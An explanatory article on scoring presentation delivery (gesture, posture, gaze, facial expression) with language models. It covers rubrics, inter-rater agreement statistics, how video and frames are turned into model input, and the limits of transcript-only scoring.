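# Scoring gesture, posture and facial expression in recorded presentations with language models

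## What is scored and how well human raters agree

Automated scoring of presentation delivery means using software to judge how a speaker uses body and face in a recorded talk. Teachers and examiners make the same judgement by eye, usually with a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of each level of performance. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, are now candidates for this task. Many also accept pictures, sound or video, and other software can turn a speaker's movements into words or numbers that any language model can process. How far to trust the resulting scores depends on what they measure and on the quality of the human scores they are compared with.

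Nonverbal behaviour here means gesture, posture, gaze, movement and facial expression. Rubrics usually score tone of voice, pace and volume separately, as vocal delivery.

### Cue, quality and inner state

*A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (Becerra, Cobos and Daza, 2026) describes SOPHIAS, a collection of 50 student presentations from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. A typical recording shows one engineering student about four metres from a webcam, speaking for just under ten minutes on an assigned topic. A teacher and two classmates score the talk on a rubric. A research assistant marks events such as eye contact and nervous movements as they happen, and many of the speakers wear a smartwatch that records heart rate.

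Did the speaker gesture? Was the gesturing good? Did the speaker feel confident?

Deciding whether the speaker gestured means detecting a cue, which is one observable behaviour such as crossed arms, a pointing hand or a look at the audience. Observers can mostly settle this by pausing the video. They still need a convention, for example on whether pressing the slide clicker counts as a gesture, but once they share one they have little to disagree about.

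A delivery score judges the quality of the gesturing on a rubric. That judgement depends on the audience, the topic and the words the gestures accompany, so two competent teachers can watch the same gestures and give a 2 and a 4 without either having missed anything.

A recording does not directly show whether the speaker felt confident. The student can report this afterwards, and heart rate gives weak evidence of it, since both stress and exertion raise heart rate. A rater with only the video has to infer the feeling from behaviour, and psychologists disagree about how much people can infer from faces.

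Datasets often mix cues, judgements of quality and inner states. The SOPHIAS labels include eye contact (a cue), natural gestures (a judgement of quality) and "Stressed" (an inner state), all on one timeline. One trained annotator revised the labels, so there is no figure for how well two annotators would agree on them. Becerra and colleagues advise having at least two people re-label a sample before any high-stakes use. A program that reproduces the "Stressed" label matches an observer's impression, but the speaker may not have been stressed. The corpus described in *A Multimodal Corpus for the Assessment of Public Speaking Ability and Anxiety* (Chollet, Wörtwein and colleagues, 2016) keeps measures of speaking anxiety, annotations of behaviour and expert ratings as separate records. Researchers can use such data to check whether fidgeting goes with anxiety.

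Confusing one cue with the whole score can also affect who seems right when a model and a human disagree. In *Enhancing Public Speaking Skills in Engineering Students Through AI*, Harsh, Prince and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, written descriptions of 20 students' movements. One student kept both hands still and overlapped for the whole talk. The model gave a 1 out of 4, presumably on the nonverbal criterion, and the human graders gave a 3. Harsh and colleagues judged the model more accurate in this case because they take a 3 to indicate active gesturing. But their nonverbal criterion also covered posture and eye contact, and a 3 required only that all three be generally good. A grader who noticed the still hands, but also an upright stance and a steady gaze, could defend the 3, so the model's correct reading of the hands does not show that its score was right.

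### What the rubrics ask raters to judge

Harsh and colleagues adapted their criteria from the Public Speaking Competence Rubric, which recurs throughout this field. In the version that Schreiber (2010) published as *Public Speaking Rubric*, it has nine core items and two optional ones, each with levels from 0 (deficient) to 4 (advanced). A single item, number 8, covers all nonverbal behaviour:

| Level | What the item describes |
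|---|---|
| 4 | Posture, gestures, face and eye contact well developed and natural, with much poise and confidence |
| 3 | Posture, gestures and face suit the speech; the speaker appears confident |
| 2 | Some reliance on notes; adequate eye contact; few distracting mannerisms |
| 1 | Heavy reliance on notes; stiff, unnatural expression |
| 0 | Eyes mostly down; nervous gestures that distract from the message or contradict it |

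The item combines cues (looking down), judgments of quality ("natural") and guesses about inner states ("nervous") in one score. The levels also don't all describe the same things. Only levels 1 and 2 mention notes, and level 2 leaves out gestures. A student who gestures well while reading from notes fits level 3 for gestures and level 1 for use of notes, and the item has no rule for choosing between them.

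One remedy is to split the item. Willoughby, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *PSCR+ interrater agreement testing scores*, replaced it with ten nonverbal items and concluded that the longer rubric is valid and reliable, although they tested agreement with only four raters scoring four talks. The Tübingen Instrument for Presentation Competence, a German rubric for school pupils, has separate items for posture, gesture, eye contact and facial expression. Sümer, Beyan and colleagues (2021) used it in *Estimating Presentation Competence using Multimodal Nonverbal Behavioral Cues* and list the wording of the items. For example, raters score whether the speaker "employs gestures convincingly" on a scale from 1 (not true) to 4 (very true). With separate items, raters know which behaviour to score, but they must still decide for themselves what counts as convincing.

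Another remedy is to tie each level to something visible. Suen and Hung (2026), in *An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback*, used a behaviourally anchored rating scale, in which short descriptions of behaviour mark points on the scale. Theirs has seven dimensions scored from 1 to 5, with descriptions at 1, 3 and 5. For eye contact, 1 means that the speaker rarely or never made it, 3 that it was occasional but not sustained, and 5 that it was consistent, confident and engaging. Most of this describes frequency, which a rater can check against the video, though "confident" is still an impression. Their dimension of nonverbal expressiveness covers only the face and head movement, so their findings on it do not carry over to hands or posture.

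### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how closely two raters' scores match on the same recordings, whether the raters are two people or a person and a model. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of recordings that both raters scored identically, but it is easy to inflate.

Suppose humans grade 100 talks and give 20 an A, 70 a B and 10 a C. A model that ignores the recordings and gives every talk a B would still have 70% exact agreement with the humans.

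Kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed exact agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce, the formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement, p_e, is the product of the two raters' shares of each grade, summed over the grades. Here that is 0.20 × 0 for A, 0.70 × 1 for B and 0.10 × 0 for C, which adds up to 0.70. Observed agreement is also 0.70, so kappa is 0 / 0.30 = 0. Another model also reaches 70%, by matching 14 of the As, 49 of the Bs and 7 of the Cs, but it gives 25 As, 58 Bs and 17 Cs in all. Its chance agreement is therefore 0.473 and its kappa is 0.43, although its exact agreement is the same as the first model's.

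Plain kappa treats scores of 4 and 3 from two raters as the same disagreement as scores of 4 and 0. Weighted kappa penalizes larger differences more, usually by the square of the distance between the scores, so a four-point gap is penalized sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Harsh and colleagues use the customary labels, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial agreement.

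The table shows the results of the common measures for the model that always answers B, with A, B and C counted as 3, 2 and 1.

| Measure | Formula | Always-B model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | identical scores / all recordings | 0.70 |
| Kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0 |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − (mean squared difference observed / mean squared difference expected by chance) | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation, single rater | variance between speakers / (variance between speakers + variance between raters + leftover variance) | 0 |
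| Correlation (Pearson's r) | covariance / (product of the two standard deviations) | undefined |
| Mean bias | average of (model score − human score) | −0.10 |
| Mean absolute error | average size of the difference | 0.30 |
| F1 for grade B | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.82 |
| F1 averaged over A, B and C | mean of the three F1 values | 0.27 |

This model has no information about any speaker, yet its scores are on average only a tenth of a grade too strict and three tenths of a grade off. Several of these numbers, reported on their own, would make it look useful.

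F1, which combines precision and recall, is used mainly for cue detection. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real occurrences that it finds. If a speaker crosses their arms ten times and a model reports twelve crossings, eight of them real, then precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. F1 ignores the moments when nothing happened and the model reported nothing, so it works for rare behaviours, where a model could otherwise score highly by never reporting them.

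Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most talks. If two raters each call 95 of 100 talks adequate and 5 poor, but pick different talks as the poor ones, they agree on 90 talks. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it led Becerra and colleagues to use Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided scores. That choice is defensible for their purpose of checking that the classroom ratings were plausible. It would be a bad choice for testing a model, because AC2 with the usual squared weights is about 0.90 for the always-B model. The low kappa in the example is also reasonable, since the two raters did not agree at all about which talks were poor.

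Correlation and mean bias pick up different failures. Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, and it ignores a constant difference in strictness. Mean bias measures that difference and nothing else. Among the 46 undergraduates in SOPHIAS, classmates' scores correlated with the teacher's at 0.59 and were on average 0.49 points higher on a ten-point scale, so the classmates ranked the talks somewhat as the teacher did and graded more kindly. Among the 19 master's students, classmates were 1.60 points more generous and the correlation with teachers was −0.44, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to 0.02. AC2 for the same comparison was 0.49, nominally moderate agreement. (All these figures are for the whole rubric, slides and content included.)

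The intraclass correlation (ICC) reflects both how similarly raters rank speakers and how similar the raters are in strictness. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between speakers. With an ICC of 0.70, the other 30% comes from differences in strictness and from inconsistency. Some versions ignore differences in strictness and measure only consistency. The same raters, working just as carefully, will get a lower ICC for a group of similar speakers than for a mixed group, because the speakers account for less of the variation.

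No single measure covers all this, and some recent evaluations give several. *PolyPresentation* (2026), an evaluation of a practice platform on 20 conference talks, reports Pearson's r, weighted kappa, an ICC and mean absolute error. Estimates from small samples also need a confidence interval. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a study of simultaneous interpreting, two raters reached an ICC of 0.926 for language quality on five recordings, but the 95% interval ran from 0.270 to 0.992, so the study describes their agreement as anywhere from poor to excellent.

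### One rater or an average of several

An ICC can describe the scores of a single rater or the average of several raters' scores. Averages are more reliable, because individual quirks partly cancel, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If one rater has reliability ρ₁, the average of k comparable raters has

ρ_k = k × ρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ₁)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three raters a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, although no individual rater has become more reliable. Rearranged as ρ₁ = ρ_k / (k − (k − 1) × ρ_k), the formula gives the reliability of a single rater, ρ₁, from the published reliability of an average over k raters, ρ_k. Published figures for presentation scoring often need this conversion before they can be compared.

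### How closely trained raters agree

ETS, the American testing organisation, studied human scoring for a possible large-scale speaking test. In *A Prototype Public Speaking Skills Assessment*, Joe, Kitchen and colleagues (2015) had experts in oral communication and experienced nonexpert raters score videos of 17 speakers on four tasks, using the Public Speaking Competence Rubric. The abstract reports that reliability between experts and nonexperts ranged from 0.23 to 0.71 across the dimensions. It was lowest for word choice (0.23), followed by persuasion (0.41), and even the experts had trouble agreeing with each other on these two. Reliability was 0.65 for visual aids and 0.63 for the holistic score. The abstract gives 0.75 for vocal expression, which exceeds its stated maximum of 0.71. It does not give a separate value for nonverbal behaviour or specify whether the coefficients are for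 one rater or an average. Joe and colleagues concluded that the tasks, rubric and training all needed significant investment before large-scale use.

They attribute the spread to how much raters have to infer, with better agreement where they infer less. The nonverbal item requires both kinds of judgment, since noticing that a speaker looks down takes almost no inference but judging poise takes a good deal. It is therefore not safe to assume that raters agree on it as well as they do on visual aids, which are at the upper end.

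These numbers also depend on the raters, training and speakers, which all differ from one study to the next. In a comparison of instruments, Sümer and colleagues list ICCs from 0.54 to 0.93 for the same rubric in its developers' own tests.

Suen and Hung report higher reliability than the ETS study, but their figures are for the average of three raters. They recruited about 30 specialists in online presentation, and three of them independently scored each of 120 instructors' videos on the anchored scale. Reliability ranged from 0.78 to 0.89 across the seven dimensions, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to roughly 0.54 to 0.73 for a single rater. If the ETS coefficients describe single raters, the two studies have nearly the same upper end. They differ more at the lower end, where the ETS range includes word choice, for which Suen and Hung have no equivalent item. Anchoring levels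 in behaviour is probably a good idea, but these two studies do not show how much it helps, since the speakers, raters and dimensions all changed along with the scale.

The most direct evidence on gesture, posture, gaze and facial expression comes from the Tübingen instrument. Sümer and colleagues used 251 three-minute talks from two rounds of a German school contest. Four raters trained for 36 hours, discussing worked examples until they agreed on what the items meant, and then each scored every video independently. The ICC of the four raters' average was above 0.60 in both rounds for gesture, eye contact and facial expression, but below 0.60 in both for posture. An ICC of 0.60 for the average of four raters corresponds to about 0.27 for a single rater, so more of the variation in one trained rater's posture scores came from noise than from differences between speakers.

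Raters may have agreed least on posture because they had to judge whether it was effective, which they could not settle just by seeing it throughout the talk. The pupils may also have stood in much the same way, since they were all reasonably good to have got that far in the contest. That similarity would lower the ICC even if the raters were careful.

Raters can also agree closely when they are scoring the wrong thing. *A Proof-of-Concept Study on Scoring Oral Presentation Videos in Higher Education* (Feng, Joe and colleagues, 2019) tested a faster scoring procedure with four novice raters and ten videos. To score delivery, the raters watched only short excerpts. Their consistency with four ten-second excerpts was somewhat similar to their consistency with full videos, and adding more excerpts helped little. To score content, they read transcripts. They were consistent with one another,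 but their scores correlated weakly with the criterion scores, and Feng and colleagues think the change from video to text was probably the reason. Reliability is necessary for a useful score but does not make it valid, and this also applies to a model that returns identical scores every time.

### The ceiling set by noisy human scores

Noise in human scores limits how well any model can appear to do. Suppose that each human score is the sum of a true value, the score that an unlimited panel of comparable raters would settle on, and a random error peculiar to the rater and the occasion. A model can in principle learn to predict the true value. It has no way to predict the error. If the model's own errors are unrelated to the raters', then

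correlation with human scores = correlation with true values × √(reliability of the human scores)

Even a model that predicts the true values perfectly can correlate with human ratings only up to the square root of the ratings' reliability. This maximum is 0.71 for one rater with a reliability of 0.5, and 0.87 for the average of three such raters, which has a reliability of 0.75. Adding two raters would therefore make the same model output seem more accurate. For posture in the German contest, the four-rater average had a reliability below 0.60, so the maximum is below 0.78.

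A model can agree with a human rater more closely than two human raters agree with each other. Two raters with reliability 0.5 correlate with each other at 0.5, because both are noisy, while a noise-free model would correlate with either at 0.71. Ramanarayanan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of time-aggregated and time-series features*, predicted presentation scores from speech and motion-capture measurements, without a language model, and did better than the human inter-rater baseline on some aspects. That is a real achievement, but a system can do this without judging any better than a careful panel would.

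Suen and Hung's scoring program is an XGBoost model, a large set of small decision trees, and again not a language model. Its rank correlation with the experts' scores was 0.72 for eye contact and 0.76 for nonverbal expressiveness. Human reliabilities of 0.78 to 0.89 put the ceiling somewhere between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise in the human scores explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. One additional expert of the same quality would correlate with the three-expert average at about 0.65 to 0.81. Their description of the program as comparable to expert ratings is therefore fair for a single expert but too generous for the panel. The test set held 15% of the speakers, about 18 people, so the program's correlations could be too high or too low.

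The ceiling accounts only for random error. If every rater marks down gestures that are unusual in their own culture, the shared penalty will count as part of the true value and reliability will go up. A model that learns the same prejudice will then correlate better with the human scores than one that does not.

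## What the model receives: transcripts, frames and video

The human raters in most of these studies watched a video. A language model scoring with the same rubric may have received the video, a few stills from it or only a transcript, and it cannot judge gestures that are missing from its input.

Suppose a three-minute recording has 30 frames a second, or 5,400 frames, each 1920 by 1080 pixels. At 72.3 seconds the speaker says "costs fell by half" and sweeps one hand downward for one second. How much of the sweep the model receives depends on how the recording is converted into input.

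### Four routes from recording to model

The cheapest option is to send only a transcript. This keeps the words and, if the transcription software records times and hesitations, a little of the vocal delivery, such as speaking rate (450 words in three minutes is 150 words a minute). It loses tone of voice and nearly everything about the body. A phrase such as "this one over here" suggests that the speaker pointed at something, but "costs fell by half" reads the same whether or not the speaker made a sweeping hand gesture.

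Frame sampling, which means choosing a few still pictures from the video, adds some information about the body to the transcript. Nine evenly spaced frames are 20 seconds apart. If they fall at 10, 30, 50 and 70 seconds and so on, they miss the sweep. A one-second gesture that could begin at any moment has only a 5% chance of coinciding with a frame. Even if the speaker made ten such gestures at unrelated moments, the nine frames would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Frames show posture more reliably. A speaker who slouches throughout will be slouching in all nine. One who slouches on and off for half the talk will probably be slouching in four or five, but could easily be slouching in three or six, so nine frames give only a rough idea of how often it happens.

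Sampling the video at one frame a second gives the model 180 frames. The frame at 73 seconds shows the hand most of the way down in the sweep. The neighbouring frames show where the hand was a second earlier and a second later, but a smooth sweep and two quick jabs could produce the same three frames, so the model gets the hand's position but not its path, speed or rhythm.

A cue that lasts *d* seconds appears in *d* × *r* frames on average when the sampling rate is *r* frames a second. If that number is below one, it is also the chance that the sampled frames include the cue.

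| Length of cue | Nine frames in three minutes | 1 frame a second | 4 frames a second | 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 1% chance | 20% chance | 80% chance | 6 frames |
| 1 second | 5% chance | 1 frame | 4 frames | 30 frames |
| 5 seconds | 25% chance | 5 frames | 20 frames | 150 frames |

Detecting the rhythm of a gesture takes more frames than detecting that the gesture occurred. If a speaker beats the air exactly twice a second, frames taken once a second always show the hand at the same point of the beat, so it looks still. Recovering a regular movement takes more than two samples per cycle, which here means more than four frames a second. Real gestures are less regular, so frames taken once a second would show the hand in different positions, but they still wouldn't capture the rhythm. A higher frame rate makes more information available but does not guarantee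 that a model will use it. Zhou, Palaguachi and colleagues, in *How Do Analytic Design Choices Shape MLLM-Based Detection of Non-Verbal Behaviors*, found no consistent gain between one and four frames a second when a small open model, Molmo2-8B, was used to detect behaviours in classroom video.

Sound, if the model accepts it, restores tone, pace and volume. It could in principle also show whether a gesture falls on the word it is meant to stress, but one frame per second is too infrequent to tell.

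The remaining route measures movement first. Pose tracking software locates joints and hands in every frame and outputs their coordinates, and another program turns these into text for the language model. With 17 joints and two coordinates each, the recording yields 183,600 numbers, too many to be practical as text, so developers usually summarise them. A summary might report that the right wrist dropped 40 centimetres between 72.3 and 73.3 seconds, which preserves the sweep better than one frame a second does. If it reports only that the hands moved for 35% of the talk, the sweep is lost.

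Measurements also limit the model to what somebody chose to track. Wrist coordinates do not distinguish an open palm from a pointing finger, and body tracking alone captures little of the face. Gaze requires its own series of steps. Zhou and colleagues describe detecting the face, locating facial landmarks, estimating head pose and then estimating gaze, with each step trained separately and needing calibration. An error in an early step reaches the language model as a number that looks like any other. If a lectern hides the speaker's hands and the tracker guesses their position, a text-only model has no image to check the guess against. The written movement descriptions that Harsh and colleagues gave to Gemini 1.5 Pro carry the same risk.

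### How a picture becomes tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A multimodal model has to turn pictures into tokens too. Typically, software shrinks the picture if it is too large and cuts it into square patches. A neural network called an encoder then converts each patch into a list of numbers, and the language model processes these lists alongside the words.

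According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer documentation for Claude, each patch is 28 by 28 pixels, so the cost of an image in tokens is

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. One frame of the recording costs 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. OpenAI's guide to image inputs gives 32-pixel patches for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The same frame then needs 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches, which OpenAI multiplies by 1.2 and bills as 2,448 tokens.

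The face takes up very little of this. If the speaker is 1.75 metres tall and fills 80% of the frame's height, each centimetre of the speaker spans about five pixels. The head is then roughly 115 pixels high and 80 wide. That is less than half a percent of the picture, an area equal to about 12 of Claude's 2,691 patches. An eyebrow raised by half a centimetre moves two or three pixels.

Resizing the frame can erase even that detail. OpenAI's "low" detail setting shrinks the frame to 512 by 288 pixels, or 144 patches. The head is then 31 pixels high, smaller than a single patch, and the eyebrow moves by less than one pixel. No later step can recover detail lost in resizing. Dividing the frame into patches is less destructive, because the numbers that encode a patch can in principle keep most of its detail, though how much they keep depends on the encoder's training.

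Gemini uses a fixed number of tokens per frame. Google's developer documentation, *Video understanding*, lists 66 at low resolution, which it describes as the default, and 258 at high resolution. If the tokens are spread evenly over a 1920 by 1080 frame, each covers about 31,000 pixels at low resolution, more than three times the area of this speaker's head, and about 8,000 at high resolution, slightly less than the head. These averages do not prove that Gemini misses a smile at this distance, but the default is probably a poor choice for scoring facial expression.

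Cropping helps if the camera recorded enough detail. When a developer sends Claude a whole 3840 by 2160 frame, the system shrinks it to 2576 by 1449. A 1200 by 2000 pixel crop of just the speaker stays at full size, and the head then has about 47 patches instead of 12. Some models do something similar automatically, such as Molmo2, which divides pictures into overlapping crops to keep fine detail. Cropping just the head from the smaller recording is riskier, because Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate or make mistakes with images under 200 pixels.

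A higher frame rate also leaves fewer tokens for the detail in each frame. All 5,400 frames at 258 tokens each would come to about 1.4 million tokens, more than the one million that many Gemini models can take in at once (their context window). The frames would fit at 66 tokens each.

### What the current models accept

Of the three leading model families, only Gemini takes video files directly. Google says that all Gemini models process video, but its September 2026 documentation predates Gemini 4 and lists no model newer than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the Gemini column below may not match Gemini 4 in every detail. GPT-6.2 Astra accepts text and images but not audio or video, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra* page in the software directory TrustList. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same restrictions for the previous model. Anthropic's image rules cover Claude Fable 5.2 and list only still-image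 formats.

| | Gemini | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video file | Yes | No | No, still images only |
| Default sampling | 1 frame a second | None; the sender chooses frames | None; the sender chooses frames |
| Sound | Yes, 32 tokens a second | No | None with image input |
| Detail per frame | 66 tokens by default, 258 at high resolution | Up to 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels* | Up to 4,784 patches of 28 × 28 pixels; longest side 2,576 pixels |
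| Limit per request | About 3 hours at low resolution or 1 hour at high, with a one-million-token context | 1,500 images*; 922,000 input tokens | 600 images, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token context |

*OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Astra.

A three-minute recording is well within Gemini's limits. It uses about 18,000 tokens at the default settings, including sound, and about 54,000 at high resolution. But limits can differ between services. Google Cloud's *Video understanding*, the documentation for Google's business platform, lists a maximum of ten seconds for at least one model.

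The two image-only models can work from a video if someone extracts the frames first. At 2,448 tokens a frame, only about 375 frames fit into GPT-6.2 Astra's input, or two a second for the whole recording, although its limit of 1,500 images would allow more than eight. At low detail all 1,500 fit easily, but the speaker's head is then smaller than one patch. A single request can therefore show hand movement or facial detail, but hardly both, unless the developer crops the frames or splits the recording. Claude's limit of 600 images allows just over three frames a second.

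Extracted frames also arrive without timestamps, since neither OpenAI's models nor Claude read image metadata. Unless the developer labels each frame with its time, the model can only estimate which words went with which gesture.

Gemini's default of one frame a second is adjustable, and Google cautions that it may miss details in rapid motion. Google added an alternative "agentic" mode to its documentation on 1 September 2026, according to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of documentation changes. In this mode the model moves around the timeline and loads the transcript, frames or sound it needs for the question. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and about 7% higher quality on long videos. According to the technology site tbreak, Google's suggested uses include finding split-second changes that one frame a second misses and counting repeated physical movements.

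This could suit gesture well, and it makes the limits of fixed sampling matter less. But the model might examine one student's hands closely and judge another mostly from the transcript, so their scores could differ because of how it searched the videos. Fixed sampling is cruder but treats every speaker alike. Google recommends it for short clips when speed matters and for any task that needs precision across every frame.

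### When a file changes on the way

These limits apply to the API, the programming interface through which developers send requests to a model. Chat products add their own software between the user and the model, and their limits can be much tighter. Claude's chat site accepts 20 images per message, while the API accepts up to 600. Twenty frames spaced evenly through the three-minute recording are nine seconds apart, so a one-second gesture has an 11% chance of appearing in one of them.

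A chat product whose model takes only images may refuse an uploaded video. It may also extract some frames, transcribe the soundtrack or drop the file without telling the user which. "We uploaded the video to ChatGPT" therefore doesn't describe what the model received. This matters for published research because *Educational Evaluation with MLLMs* (2025), a study of student work that includes presentation videos, chose its four models partly because all were available through web interfaces.

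An API can also lose material without warning. Claude uses only the first frame of an animated image, so it receives a two-second animation of a nod as a still image of a head. By default, oversized images are scaled down without an error message. In Gemini's agentic mode, if a developer manages the conversation history and leaves out the earlier processing steps, the model no longer has the video when it answers the next question, and the developer gets no error.

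Developers can check whether Gemini received a video. *Video understanding*, a guide from APIYI, a reseller of model access, recommends looking at the token counts that Gemini returns for each type of input. APIYI's ten-second test clip used 660 video tokens, which is exactly ten frames at 66 tokens each. If the count has no entry for video, the model did not receive one. Chat users seldom see these counts, and a fluent answer doesn't show that the model received the video, because a model can produce a mirage, a confident description of a video that nobody supplied.

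### What each route could preserve

The table assumes the three-minute recording, a visible speaker and a successful upload. It shows what a perfect reader could recover from the input, though a given model may recover less.

| Cue | Transcript only | Nine frames and transcript | Video at 1 frame a second | Movement measurements as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture held for most of the talk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the summary includes it |
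| One-second gesture | Only a hint, if the words refer to it | 5% chance of one picture | Hand position, but not path, speed or rhythm | Path, speed and rhythm; hand shape only with finger tracking |
| Nod | No | No, at most a tilted head | Rarely; head position without the movement | Yes, with head tracking at a high frame rate |
| Gaze | No | Nine moments, if the eyes are large enough | Rough share of time, if the eyes are large enough; many quick glances lost | Only with head or eye tracking |
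| Expression lasting 0.2 seconds | No | 1% chance | 20% chance, if the face is large enough | Only with face tracking at a high frame rate |

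## What text-only models can score

A text-only model can return a score for gesture without seeing the speaker. If it has only a transcript, it has to guess the score from the words, and these guesses go wrong because the transcript lacks evidence about the body. If pose tracking and face software have already turned the recording into labels such as "arms crossed", the model can work from those, but its scores go wrong when the labels omit or distort what the speaker did.

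### Guessing delivery from the words

A proxy is a measure that stands in for another because the two tend to go together. Well-prepared speakers probably produce clearer sentences, and they may also stand more comfortably and gesture more freely. In a group where that holds, a model that judges only the sentences will score gesture somewhat better than chance, because clarity serves as a proxy for gesture. But the pattern may not hold for a particular speaker.

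One student may speak fluently from a well-organized script while standing rigid with both hands on the lectern. Another may have a muddled script but move expressively, with gestures that fit the points they accompany. A model that sees only the transcripts is likely to score the first student's gestures too high and the second's too low.

How often this happens depends on how closely good words and good movement go together. Schmälzle, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Moment of Capture*, measured this with motion-capture recordings of 60 science talks. They transferred the movements to neutral animated figures, which removed the speakers' looks, age and gender. About 15 people watched each animation in silence and rated how engaging the speaker was. Other people watched the same animations with the speech added in a standardised synthetic voice. The silent ratings correlated at 0.51 with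 the ratings of movement and speech together. With a language model's ratings of the transcripts, they correlated at only 0.27. (The paper does not name the model. An earlier transcript study by the same group used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.)

A correlation of 0.27 means that the transcript ratings account for about 7% of the variation in the movement ratings. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the speaker with the better transcript in a random pair will also be the more engaging mover about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 60 talks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.49, so the link could be almost absent or fairly strong. Noise in the ratings also lowers the measured correlation. If both sets of ratings had a reliability of 0.8, the underlying correlation would be about 0.34. The viewers saw figures without facial expression or gaze and rated engagement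 in general, so scores on a rubric item for gesture and posture might correlate differently with the transcript ratings.

Suppose the fluent student is two standard deviations above the class average in words and two below it in movement. Using the same correlation, the best guess for movement based on words is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 standard deviations above average, which is further from the truth than the class average itself. If the expressive student has the opposite scores, the guess is wrong by the same amount in the other direction. Over the whole class, the proxy still reduces the typical error by about 4%. But it makes the estimates worse for students whose words and delivery differ, and a separate delivery score would be most useful for those students.

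An experiment designed for another purpose comes close to testing this. In *PIAS*, Hosseini-Kivanani, Taghva and Niebuhr had 11 Persian speakers give the same short scripted presentation three times: seated, standing, and with encouragement to gesture. Since the script did not change, a model given only the transcripts would have very little to tell the versions apart. But an index of voice and gesture averaged 13.5 out of 100 for the seated talks, 29.5 for the standing ones and 76.6 for those where gesturing was encouraged. The index correlated at 0.84 with trained instructors' ratings of overall impact. The version with gestures always came last, so practice may explain some of the increase.

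### Why transcript scores can still match human ratings

In some studies, models that read only transcripts nevertheless agree well with human raters. How to interpret this agreement depends on what the raters were scoring and whether they had seen the speaker.

Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Audience Engagement*, had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, rate transcripts of 128 science talks for quality. The models' ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of 60 people, who also worked from transcripts and neither watched nor heard the talks. They read the first fifth of 24 transcripts, up to a page each, because full transcripts had proved too long for raters. The 0.69 therefore measures agreement about the text. Schmälzle and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse nonverbal cues.

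They also found that the first 10% of a transcript predicted a model's rating of the whole text fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.61. Using three quarters of the transcript raised the correlation only to 0.72. The missing quarter is unlikely to have changed the quality of most talks that much, so some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from inconsistency in the models' ratings.

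Barkar, Chollet and colleagues got much worse results in *Decoding Persuasiveness in Eloquence Competitions*, which used 227 talks from a French contest in which doctoral students explain their research in three minutes. Three annotators had rated each talk's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The researchers asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, for that rating directly. They also had a language model grade nine aspects of the transcript, such as structure, metaphor and storytelling, and used a simple regression to predict the rating from those grades. A second regression used hand-crafted lexical features, which are statistics such as vocabulary richness or the share of emotional words.

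| Method | Root mean squared error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 rates the transcript directly | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Regression on criteria graded by a language model | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Regression on lexical features | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Every talk gets the average rating | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Root mean squared error is measured in rating points and gives extra weight to large errors. Without the graded criteria, Llama 3 had a higher error than a method that ignores the transcript and gives every speaker the average rating. With them, its error was about the same as that method's. Across all talks and prompts, GPT-4o-mini had an error of 1.48, compared with 0.89 for Llama 3.

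The lexical features have the lowest root mean squared error but the highest median error, so their lead depends on avoiding a few large errors. An error of 0.51, compared with 0.60 for the average-rating method, should mean that the features explain roughly a quarter of the variation in the ratings, but the reported value is slightly below zero. If both figures refer to the same test talks, one of them is probably wrong, and the advantage of the hand-crafted features is uncertain.

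The human ratings were also a poor standard for judging the models. Barkar and colleagues report 11% agreement among the annotators. If that is the reliability of a single rater, the average of three has a reliability of 0.27, and even a perfect model could correlate with that average at only about 0.52. Barkar and colleagues do not say whether the annotators watched the talks. If they did, the models may have failed partly because they could not see or hear the delivery, as well as because they judged the words badly. The models were also small and are now old, so their errors do not show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would score the same transcripts.

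The most favourable result comes from medicine. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on recorded conversations with standardised patients, people trained to play a patient. The model received only transcripts, whereas 13 standardised patients rated the people they had just talked to and four others watched the videos. The model's ratings still had an intraclass correlation of 0.746 with the human average (95% interval 0.640 to 0.830). Comparing each human source of ratings with the average of the others gave values from 0.596 to 0.780.

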